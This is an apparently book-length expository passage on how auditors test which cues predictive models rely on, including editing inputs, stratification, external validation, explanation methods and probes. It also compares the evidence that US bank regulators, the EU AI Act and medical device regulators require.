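A dataset audit doesn't show whether a particular model uses a cue. To find out, the auditor can change the cue, leave everything else alone and compare the scores. This takes only the ability to query the model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the procedure for models that classify text:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, writing each one as a short program that returns true or false.
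2. The auditor keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. A language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer. The program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
4. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls clearly, the auditor concludes that the classifier was using the pattern.

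Ravuru and Srivastava tested two classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier based on BERT used nine of ten patterns that remained after the second step, and the one based on RoBERTa, a later language model, used six. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It raised the odds of a contradiction about tenfold in the data, so a dataset audit would probably have ranked it near the top, but neither classifier relied on it.

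People checked 100 of the edits and found that six had changed the correct answer. If an example contained several patterns, the rewriting removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. The method also misses anything that a simple program can't express, such as topic or style. In a collection of online comments, it found patterns for six of the eight demographic identities that people had labelled, but none for "male" or "female".

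A large effect doesn't prove a fault either, because a good model should respond strongly to a lesion. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) shows this in simulated traffic, where the researchers knew which objects should matter to a self-driving car. A test that flagged every object with a strong influence on the car's plan caught most of the irrelevant ones, but only 34% of the objects it flagged were irrelevant. Most of the others were objects the car should respond to, such as a vehicle about to cut in.

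### Comparing cases that share the cue

When a cue is hard to edit cleanly, the auditor can stratify, comparing only cases in which the cue is the same. In the scan example, the tag model gives every patient with a tag the same score, so its AUC among these patients is 0.5. The lesion model's AUC remains 0.80. One such comparison therefore distinguishes the two models once somebody suspects the tag.

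In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used stratification and other checks to audit models that predict which jokes, stories or research papers people will prefer. They first scrambled the text, because a model that still predicts well must be using something other than what the text says. They then stratified on known nuisance variables to see whether a suspected feature still mattered. For example, first-person stories may get more votes only because horror prompts attract both votes and first-person stories. Finally, they asked a language model whether each feature measured the quality of the work or just how it was collected.

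The audit was tested by planting a footnote mark in 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones. The mark alone gives an AUC of (0.55 + 0.85)/2 = 0.70, which drops to 0.50 within strata. The audit caught all the planted cues. Real nuisances may be less obvious than a planted mark, and the language model's judgement of them is harder to check.

In predicting votes for stories, removing the effect of up to 70 nuisance features lowered the AUC from 0.79 towards 0.73, so about a fifth of the model's advantage over chance came from those features. Stratifying also changes what the model predicts. If it can't use length, for example, it predicts which of several equally long stories people prefer, which may not be what a publisher wants to know.

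### How many queries an auditor needs

Random testing is the simplest way to check whether a model uses a given feature. The auditor submits random pairs of cases that differ only in that feature and looks for a pair with different predictions. If 1% of all such pairs have different predictions, testing about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) examines how much faster this becomes if the model's owner also explains each decision. It assumes that the owner gives each decision as only yes or no, without a probability, and that the auditor knows the type of model.

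The most useful explanation is a counterfactual, meaning the most similar case that gets the opposite decision. For a linear model, one counterfactual is enough to show whether the model uses a given feature. Suppose a lender approves an application if 3 × income + 4 × savings exceeds some limit, and ignores the applicant's age. The smallest change that crosses the limit changes income and savings in the ratio 3 to 4, so the nearest applicant with the opposite decision has the same age. If age had any weight, that applicant's age would be different.

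Other explanations help the auditor less. An anchor describes a region around a case, and the model's decision stays the same throughout that region. In the worst case, anchors give the auditor no more information than the decisions alone, and the number of queries needed grows with the number of features. In experiments, though, typical anchors saved many queries. For a decision tree, the owner can reveal which branches led to a decision, but in the worst case the auditor still has to explore the entire tree.

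These results assume that the owner is honest. An auditor can easily confirm that the counterfactual applicant gets the opposite decision, but confirming that no applicant closer to the original also gets it would take many more queries. The one-query result also assumes that every feature can take any numerical value, so it doesn't directly apply to yes-or-no fields.

Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if two models that give the same output for every possible input must also match on that property. Sensitivity to a feature is testable in this sense. Whether the developer chose the model by its performance on the test data is not testable, because an honest developer could have arrived at exactly the same model. To find out, the auditor has to examine the workflow rather than query the model.

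### Running the workflow on data without signal

A workflow can be tested on data that contain nothing to predict. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) proposes such a falsification audit for models that forecast investment returns. The auditor generates artificial prices that look realistic, with calm and turbulent periods, but always have an expected return of zero. The developer's whole workflow then runs on them, from preparing the inputs to choosing a strategy and testing it on later data. If it regularly reports significant profits, something in the workflow is producing them, such as an input that includes information from the future.

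A second kind of artificial data imitates how recorded prices jump between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. These jumps are predictable, but nobody can make money from them. A workflow that appears to profit on this data may be free of leakage and still be useless to an investor.

Nikolopoulos also measures how much picking the best strategy inflates the results. Each strategy gets a t-statistic, its average return divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 significant. If someone tries K independent strategies on data without signal, the largest t-statistic, ignoring signs, is on average roughly

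√(2 ln(2K))

For 100 strategies, this approximate formula gives 3.3. The true average is about 2.7, which is still well above the threshold. Subtracting the winner's t-statistic on later data from its original one shows how much of the result came from the search.

Strategies often resemble each other, which makes the search smaller than it looks. To account for this, Nikolopoulos computes an effective number of strategies by dividing the square of the actual number by the sum of all squared correlations between them, including each strategy's correlation with itself. The result can be misleading. For 100 strategies with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the effective number is 3.9, but the best of them would have an average t-statistic of about 2.4, compared with 1.5 for the best of four independent strategies. Nikolopoulos warns that the measure does not suit every pattern of correlation.

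A hospital could use the same idea by shuffling the outcomes among its patients and repeating the entire development process. The AUC should then be close to 0.5. A higher value would expose errors such as using the test cases to choose inputs. To catch duplicate records, the auditor has to give all copies of a case the same shuffled outcome. The test can't detect an input that discloses the outcome, like the antibiotic orders in the first Epic sepsis model, because shuffling breaks the link between them. It also requires the developer's code and cooperation, and a workflow may pass even if its model has learned no real relationship between the inputs and the outcome. Nikolopoulos treats passing as necessary but not sufficient.

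### What another site can reveal

External validation needs only the finished model and cases from elsewhere with known outcomes, and it has exposed shortcuts that nobody was looking for, as with the covid-19 X-rays. But a fall in performance doesn't show its cause. The new patients may be harder to rank, their doctors may record the outcome differently, or a cue the model relies on may no longer predict the outcome.

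*Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* studied models that predict which proteins interact. The researchers first detected a bias by testing the models on an independent dataset. They then changed the training data or the model in ways that should remove one suspected bias at a time, and checked how performance responded.

A small external study can also miss a shortcut that has only partly failed. Suppose the tag model moves to a hospital where 75% of patients with a tag have the disease and 25% of those without one do. Its true AUC there is 0.75 instead of 0.80. With 100 patients with the disease and 100 without, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.06, so the auditor could easily see no change. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about ±0.02.

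Testing at a new hospital won't expose the cue, however large the sample, if that hospital shares the practice that created it. Auditors should therefore look for sites that differ in the suspected practice, such as how staff assign patients to scanners, even if a more similar site would be easier to recruit. It also helps to compare the test data with the intended patients on characteristics such as age, diagnosis and scanner. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* points out that this requires a good estimate of the target population.

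### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

Monitoring a model in use has the same strengths and weaknesses as external validation, but outcomes may also take years to arrive. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, check a classifier on new cases without outcomes. They fit a small model on labelled data from the original population to predict whether the classifier is right, using signs such as its confidence. They then use this model to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the original test cases and on the new ones. If a statistical test rules out a fall in accuracy larger than a margin chosen in advance, the filter outputs "suitable". Otherwise it outputs "inconclusive".

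Pouget and colleagues ran about 29,000 experiments on three public collections: satellite images, online comments and pictures of cells. On the satellite images, the filter detected every fall in accuracy of more than 3%.

The method works only if a given confidence score corresponds to the same accuracy in the new population as in the old one. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this without assumptions about how the populations differ. The tag model fails this condition at the hospital that assigns patients to scanners at random. Half the patients there still have a tag, so the model still gives scores of 80% and 20% and is as confident as before. The filter would estimate 80% accuracy and report "suitable", while the true accuracy is 50%.

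The filter can therefore detect new cases that lower a classifier's confidence, but it cannot detect a shortcut that keeps confidence high. Pouget and colleagues recommend regularly checking the estimates against at least some real outcomes, and using a stricter margin if the estimates are too optimistic.

### What heatmaps and concept tests reveal

Explanation methods promise to show what a model relies on without anyone having to guess first. They have had real successes, including the source text that one classifier used to recognise horses. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, took the approach behind that discovery further. ("Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.)

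Researchers ran the program that groups similar heatmaps on much larger collections and had people examine the unusual groups. They then checked each suspected cue with a concept test. The auditor collects images with and without the cue, finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them, and measures how the prediction changes along that direction. A concept test needs access to the model's internals and can check only cues that somebody has already thought of. In this procedure, those cues came from examining the grouped heatmaps.

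Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would reveal a cue that nobody suspected. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one class. They called a network defective only if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to that class. They also trained networks that ignored the cue.

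When the tag was visible, heatmaps from the defective networks highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal heatmap was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps from the sound networks highlighted the tag too, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 for the X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 for the dogs. An auditor who saw a bright patch over the tag could not be confident that the network used it. Concept tests raised fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes when researchers tested for them. None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

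Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants had received a warning about possible misleading cues.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
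|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people given no warning, heatmaps and concept tests lowered the defective model's rating, but only to the middle of the scale. Only the group given both a warning and the concept test clearly rejected the model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. The two positions can be reconciled. Even on images without the tag, three of the four heatmap methods that Adebayo and colleagues tried gave quite different results for sound and defective networks, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42. The heatmaps therefore contained some trace of the defect, but an auditor usually has only one model and no sound version to compare it with.

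### Probing what a model encodes

Newer methods examine a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent each image. A common test is a probe, a simple model trained to predict something like the patient's sex from the embedding. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 20 probes and related tests and compares 13 of them.

The first experiment ran 12 tests on artificial embeddings, some built with a shortcut and some without. Three of the tests flagged a shortcut every time, even when there was none. Four others never flagged one, because they depend on training behaviour or predictions that the artificial data lacked. Agreement between tests was more informative. Requiring at least seven tests to flag a shortcut gave no false alarms, but it missed weak shortcuts, which only five tests flagged.

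The evidence from real chest X-rays is weaker than the headline figures suggest. In one collection, 6 to 8 of 13 tests indicated that the networks encoded sex. The count drops to 3 to 5 of 10 without the three tests that always come out positive, and in a second collection it is 2 or 3 of 10. Age and race gave identical results in every network, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to reducing each test to a yes or no.

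A network may encode a fact without using it, as with the pathology models discussed earlier. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the example of a program that screens job applications and represents an applicant's gender internally. A probe would detect gender whether or not it affected the program's decision.

The same study also tested a way to find misleading cues that nobody has named. The researchers used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate concepts, and automatically picked out the misleading ones in a chest X-ray model. When they trained the model not to rely on these concepts, its accuracy on the worst-affected group of patients reached the highest level possible in their test. This repair is stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap because it shows that the concepts mattered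 to the model's accuracy. But the dataset was deliberately confounded, so the result doesn't show how often the method would find a cue that nobody had planted.

### Should an audit require evidence about mechanism?

Some researchers want to avoid complex models in important decisions because explanations of those models are unreliable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also disputes that simpler models are much less accurate when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or number of arrests. A model with three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

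In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, published the same year, London replied to demands for explanation by arguing that careful testing of a model for a defined use is better evidence than an account of its mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine has often had to abandon treatments that rested on convincing theories. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also recommended thorough validation rather than reliance on current explanation methods in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output but not which features there mattered, and doctors tend to assume that the network used the features they would have looked for.

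The experiments by Adebayo and colleagues support Ghassemi's criticism of heatmaps and are consistent with the view of Rudin, who also rejects such explanations. But an interpretable model can still be a bad one. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* describes a simulated audit in which a logistic regression had a gap of 0.256 between men and women on a common fairness measure. A random forest, which is much harder to interpret, had a gap of 0.055, small enough to be due to chance.

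The comparison with aspirin is also weak because a drug works in much the same way in any hospital, whereas the link between a scanner's tag and a disease depends on local habits that can change in a week. Validation results therefore carry over to new settings less reliably for a model than for a drug, and an auditor who knows which inputs the model uses can tell which changes to watch for. With the pneumonia models, for example, researchers could read a simple set of rules and notice that asthma seemed to lower the risk of death. No measure on the test data would have flagged this as a problem. Validation also helps only if somebody does it, and Shroff found that few AI devices have been tested on patients' outcomes.

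When a model uses a few dozen meaningful inputs, it therefore makes sense to require a readable one unless the developer can show that a complex one predicts substantially better. For images and free text, readable models are often less accurate, so an auditor has to rely on testing the model with edited inputs and at varied external sites, and can use heatmaps to help decide what to edit.

### Which test finds which defect

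The table includes tests from earlier sections, such as the pocket audits that search for groups with hidden errors.

| Defect | Tests that can find it | Access needed | What can remain unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that cancel in an average | Calibration by group; pocket audit; lower bound on grouping loss | Features, scores and outcomes | Errors in small groups, or along facts that nobody recorded |
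| Unfair treatment despite calibration within groups | Calibration by omitted facts; number of people affected at the threshold | Group membership and the omitted facts | Bias in the recorded outcome |
| Shortcut | Dataset audit to suggest cues; editing or stratifying to confirm them; external validation | Recorded attributes; queries; outcomes from another site | Cues that nobody suspects and that also work at the new site |
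| Underspecification | Stress tests on every retrained version | The finished model, and ideally the training procedure | Behaviour under conditions that nobody tested |
| Response to an input that never varies in the audit data | Search for constant inputs; queries that change them; reading the weights | Features; free queries or model internals | Rare combinations and deliberately hidden triggers |
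| Proxy label | Comparison with a second measure of the outcome | Independent measurements, at least for a sample | Faults that both measures share |
| Leakage through faulty testing | Rerunning the workflow on shuffled or artificial data; testing on later cases | Code, training data and new cases | Errors in steps that the auditor cannot rerun |
| Input that discloses the outcome | Discarding predictions made after the first sign that staff suspected it | Times of all records and treatments | Suspicions that staff acted on but did not record |
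| Missing outcomes caused by past decisions | Upper and lower bounds; comparison with more lenient decision-makers; random approvals | Records of who decided each case | Outcomes for people whom nobody would accept |
| Decline in a new population or period | Monitoring with outcomes; suitability filter without them | Recent scores, and preferably some outcomes | Changes that leave the model as confident as before |
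| Harmful effect on decisions | Trial that randomises access to the model | Control over who sees the scores | Effects of later versions, or in places that respond differently |

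## What do regulators ask for as evidence that a model is fit for use?

US bank supervisors, the EU and medical device regulators have all revised what they expect of models since the start of 2025. They all ask how well a model predicts. They also ask how it reaches its predictions, but mostly they ask the developer to describe the model, which is less demanding than asking for tests of what it relies on. None of their main documents sets a minimum AUC or a maximum calibration error.

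### US banks

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It divides validation into three parts:

- Conceptual soundness: reviewers assess the model's design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the tests run during development.
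- Outcomes analysis: they compare the model's outputs with what actually happened.
- Ongoing monitoring: they check whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change.

Only the review of conceptual soundness deals with how a model works. The regulators accept that reviewing the theory behind a model isn't always practical, and suggest interpretability measures or a comparison with other models instead. A bank can choose either, but they don't reveal the same faults. For the lender in an earlier section who scored applicants only by their address, an interpretability measure would show that income had no effect on the score, but a comparison with a second model that also used only the address would show close agreement and wouldn't reveal the fault.

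The pages on outcomes analysis don't specify any measure of calibration or ranking or mention subgroups, and they leave the thresholds to the bank. Lenders see repayments only on loans they granted, so a score can pass outcomes analysis and still be badly wrong about rejected applicants. To notice this, reviewers of conceptual soundness would have to ask who is missing from the data.

The regulators define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A score that turns away creditworthy people therefore counts as a problem mainly if it costs the bank money, and borrowers have to rely on separate laws against discrimination. The OCC, one of the three regulators, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

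Banks don't have to follow SR 26-2. It states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe practices. If a bank never validated its credit score, an examiner would therefore have to show that this led to such a violation or practice before regulators could act. The regulators still recommend that each model be challenged by independent experts with enough standing in the bank to force changes.

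The guidance covers ordinary statistical models and most machine learning, but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The regulators say these are too new and fast-changing to include, and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. The OCC said in April that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

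Banks often buy models from vendors who keep the code and training data secret. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still expect the bank to understand such a model's design, development data and performance, and to monitor its results. They don't say how a bank should do this if the vendor refuses to help. A bank can usually query a model it has bought without restriction, which would at least show how the score responds to each input.

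### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding. Its list of high-risk systems includes models that assess people's creditworthiness and some that help the police estimate how likely a person is to offend. Many medical devices that use AI also count as high-risk, through the EU's product safety laws.

Article 15 of the 2024 Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout its life. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which measures of accuracy were used. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and to attacks such as tampering with the training data. If it keeps learning after release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.

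Article 15 doesn't specify which measures to use or what level is appropriate. A provider could report an accuracy of 90% for the flat model of the first section, which gave every patient the same 10% risk, and the article has no rule for judging that figure. The detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the EU's request. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. But *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the standards for high-risk systems were late. In March 2026, providers still had no harmonised standard for choosing measures or thresholds.

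This delay was a main reason for changing the timetable. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the start date depend on when standards or other help with compliance became available. The rules would apply to uses such as credit scoring six months after that point, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they would apply twelve months after the same point, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest. An industry group wanted these two dates fixed, whether or not the standards were ready.

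Those dates come from the proposal. The EU adopted the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 8 July 2026, and the binding dates are those in Article 113 of the amended Act.

Other parts of the 2024 Act require a closer look at a model than Article 15 does. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible biases and to state what the data are supposed to measure. This could expose a proxy label. The developer of the care-management algorithm would have had to state that it used medical costs as a measure of illness, and a reviewer could have asked whether costs measured illness equally well for Black and white patients. Article 13 requires the instructions to give the system's performance for specific groups where appropriate. The technical documentation must explain the system's general logic, its main design choices and what it is meant to optimise.

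A provider can't check calibration by ethnicity without data on people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects. Niestadt reports that the Commission proposed letting companies use such data, with safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The EU's data protection authorities asked for strict limits on this use. The Commission also proposed dropping the standard template for the plans that providers must make to monitor their systems after release.

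Outsiders may not see all of this evidence. For most of the listed uses, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The rules for medical devices may also change. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a new clause that allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers.

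### Medical devices

The most detailed requests come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) lists what a company should submit when it applies to sell a device that uses AI. It isn't binding, and the FDA still labelled it a draft in July 2026.

The agency recommends testing on data from sites not used in development, and suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be suitable. It warns that a model can learn a cue such as a ruler in pictures of melanoma, which is hard to notice if the test data contain it too. Three hospitals are therefore enough only if they differ in the practice that produces the cue, such as how staff assign patients to scanners.

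Companies should also report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease type, site and equipment. But a group has to be large enough to support a firm statistical conclusion only if the company makes a specific claim about it. Suppose a subgroup includes 50 patients with the disease and the device detects it in 40 of them. The device's sensitivity in that subgroup is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a serious shortfall could easily go unnoticed.

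The overall result has to meet a stricter standard. The company sets a goal in advance, and normally the whole 95% confidence interval has to be above it. If the goal is a sensitivity of 80%, a device that detects 85 of 100 cases fails because its interval starts at about 78%. A device that detects 340 of 400 has the same sensitivity but passes because its interval starts at about 81.5%.

For devices that give a continuous risk score, the FDA's draft guidance lists calibration plots, ROC curves and decision curves as "some" possible methods. Because calibration is optional, a company could follow the draft and submit only the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which can't show whether the predicted risks are too high.

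Ordinary test results can overstate the accuracy of a device that rejects some images as poor quality, because the rejected images may be the hard cases. The FDA advises companies to recalculate accuracy as if the device had misclassified every rejected image. Suppose device A rejects 200 of 1,000 photographs and classifies 760 of the other 800 correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Device B rejects 50 and classifies 855 of the other 950 correctly, an accuracy of 90%. Counting the rejected photographs as errors lowers A's accuracy to 76% and B's to 85.5%.

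The FDA wants a description of the model's inputs, structure and training that would allow a competent specialist to build an equivalent model. This helps a reviewer notice a suspicious input, but because of underspecification, it doesn't show what the finished model relies on. The agency doesn't require heatmaps or other explanations, and warns that badly designed ones could significantly mislead users.

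For devices that support a doctor's decision, the agency may want a study comparing doctors' performance with and without the device, which is usually the main test in medical imaging. Such a study comes closer than any AUC to measuring the effect on decisions, although a more accurate reading of a scan doesn't always lead to better treatment.

Monitoring after approval is mostly voluntary. The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices cleared as substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which is the usual route for AI devices. It may require one for new types of device or for those that need full approval. Companies must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but people may not trace any of these events back to a model whose probabilities drift slowly.

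The FDA has since looked for better methods. It called for evidence on 30 September 2025, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency acknowledges that companies test many devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. It asks which measures people use in practice, what prompts them to examine a device more closely, and how users affect performance. None of the questions mentions calibration or subgroups, and the document sets no policy.

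In August 2025 the FDA also issued final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. Under such a plan, a company gets approval in advance for specified changes to a model and can then make them without applying again. This makes it easier to correct a model that has drifted. The tests in the plan are important because each retrained version may rely on different cues.

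National regulators also work together in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Its April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, comes closest to treating a model's decision mechanism as evidence, though it is neither regulation nor guidance. It advises developers to choose inputs that make biological sense, consider simpler models where users need to understand them, and run stress tests. A model that is hard to explain may need more clinical evidence.

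The draft also suggests that testing on a wide variety of datasets can make up for unclear reasons for choosing the inputs, but this is true only if the datasets differ in the cue that matters.

The IMDRF draft recommends monitoring performance by demographic group, disease subtype and site, and deciding in advance what size of decline or gap should prompt an investigation. Its list of common measures includes accuracy, AUC and mean squared error, but no measure of calibration alone. For predicted probabilities, the mean squared error is the Brier score, which depends on both calibration and resolution.

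### Which defects each regime could catch

The table assumes that developers do everything the documents recommend or require, including the parts that aren't binding.

| Defect | US banks | EU AI Act | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that cancel in an average | Only if the bank decides to check groups | Possible, where the provider reports results by group | Likely for large groups on the list |
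| Unfair treatment despite calibration within groups | Unlikely | Possible, through the examination for bias | Unlikely |
| Shortcut | Possible, if the bank chooses interpretability measures | Possible, through the checks on data and robustness | Likely, if test sites differ in the practice behind the cue |
| Underspecification | Possible, if the bank validates each new version | Possible, but planned changes need no new assessment | Possible, through stress tests |
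| Response to an input that never varies in the audit data | Possible, through the review of design | Possible, through the technical documentation | Possible, if the company tests foreseeable changes in inputs |
| Proxy label | Possible, through the review of data | Likely, if reviewers question the stated assumptions | Likely, since companies must justify how they established the true condition |
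| Leakage through faulty testing | Likely, if the bank tests on later data | Possible, since test data must be independent | Likely |
| Input that discloses the outcome | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Missing outcomes caused by past decisions | Unlikely | Possible, through the search for gaps in the data | Possible, through the plan for missing results |
| Decline in a new population or period | Likely | Likely | Likely with a monitoring plan, which is often optional |
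| Harmful effect on decisions | Unlikely, unless the bank loses money | Possible, since providers must manage risks to health and rights | Possible, if the company studies patients' outcomes |

Any list of inputs would have shown that the first Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders. But the test that revealed the problem discards predictions made after doctors first suspected sepsis, and none of these documents specifically calls for that test.

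Monitoring can also prompt the wrong response to a harmful model. The bank regulators and the IMDRF both mention recalibrating or retraining a model whose performance has declined. In the radiotherapy example, an alarm for a falling AUC would not have gone off, and retraining after a calibration alarm would have made the harmful policy look right. Before retraining, the hospital would have to check whether its own treatment decisions had caused the change in calibration.
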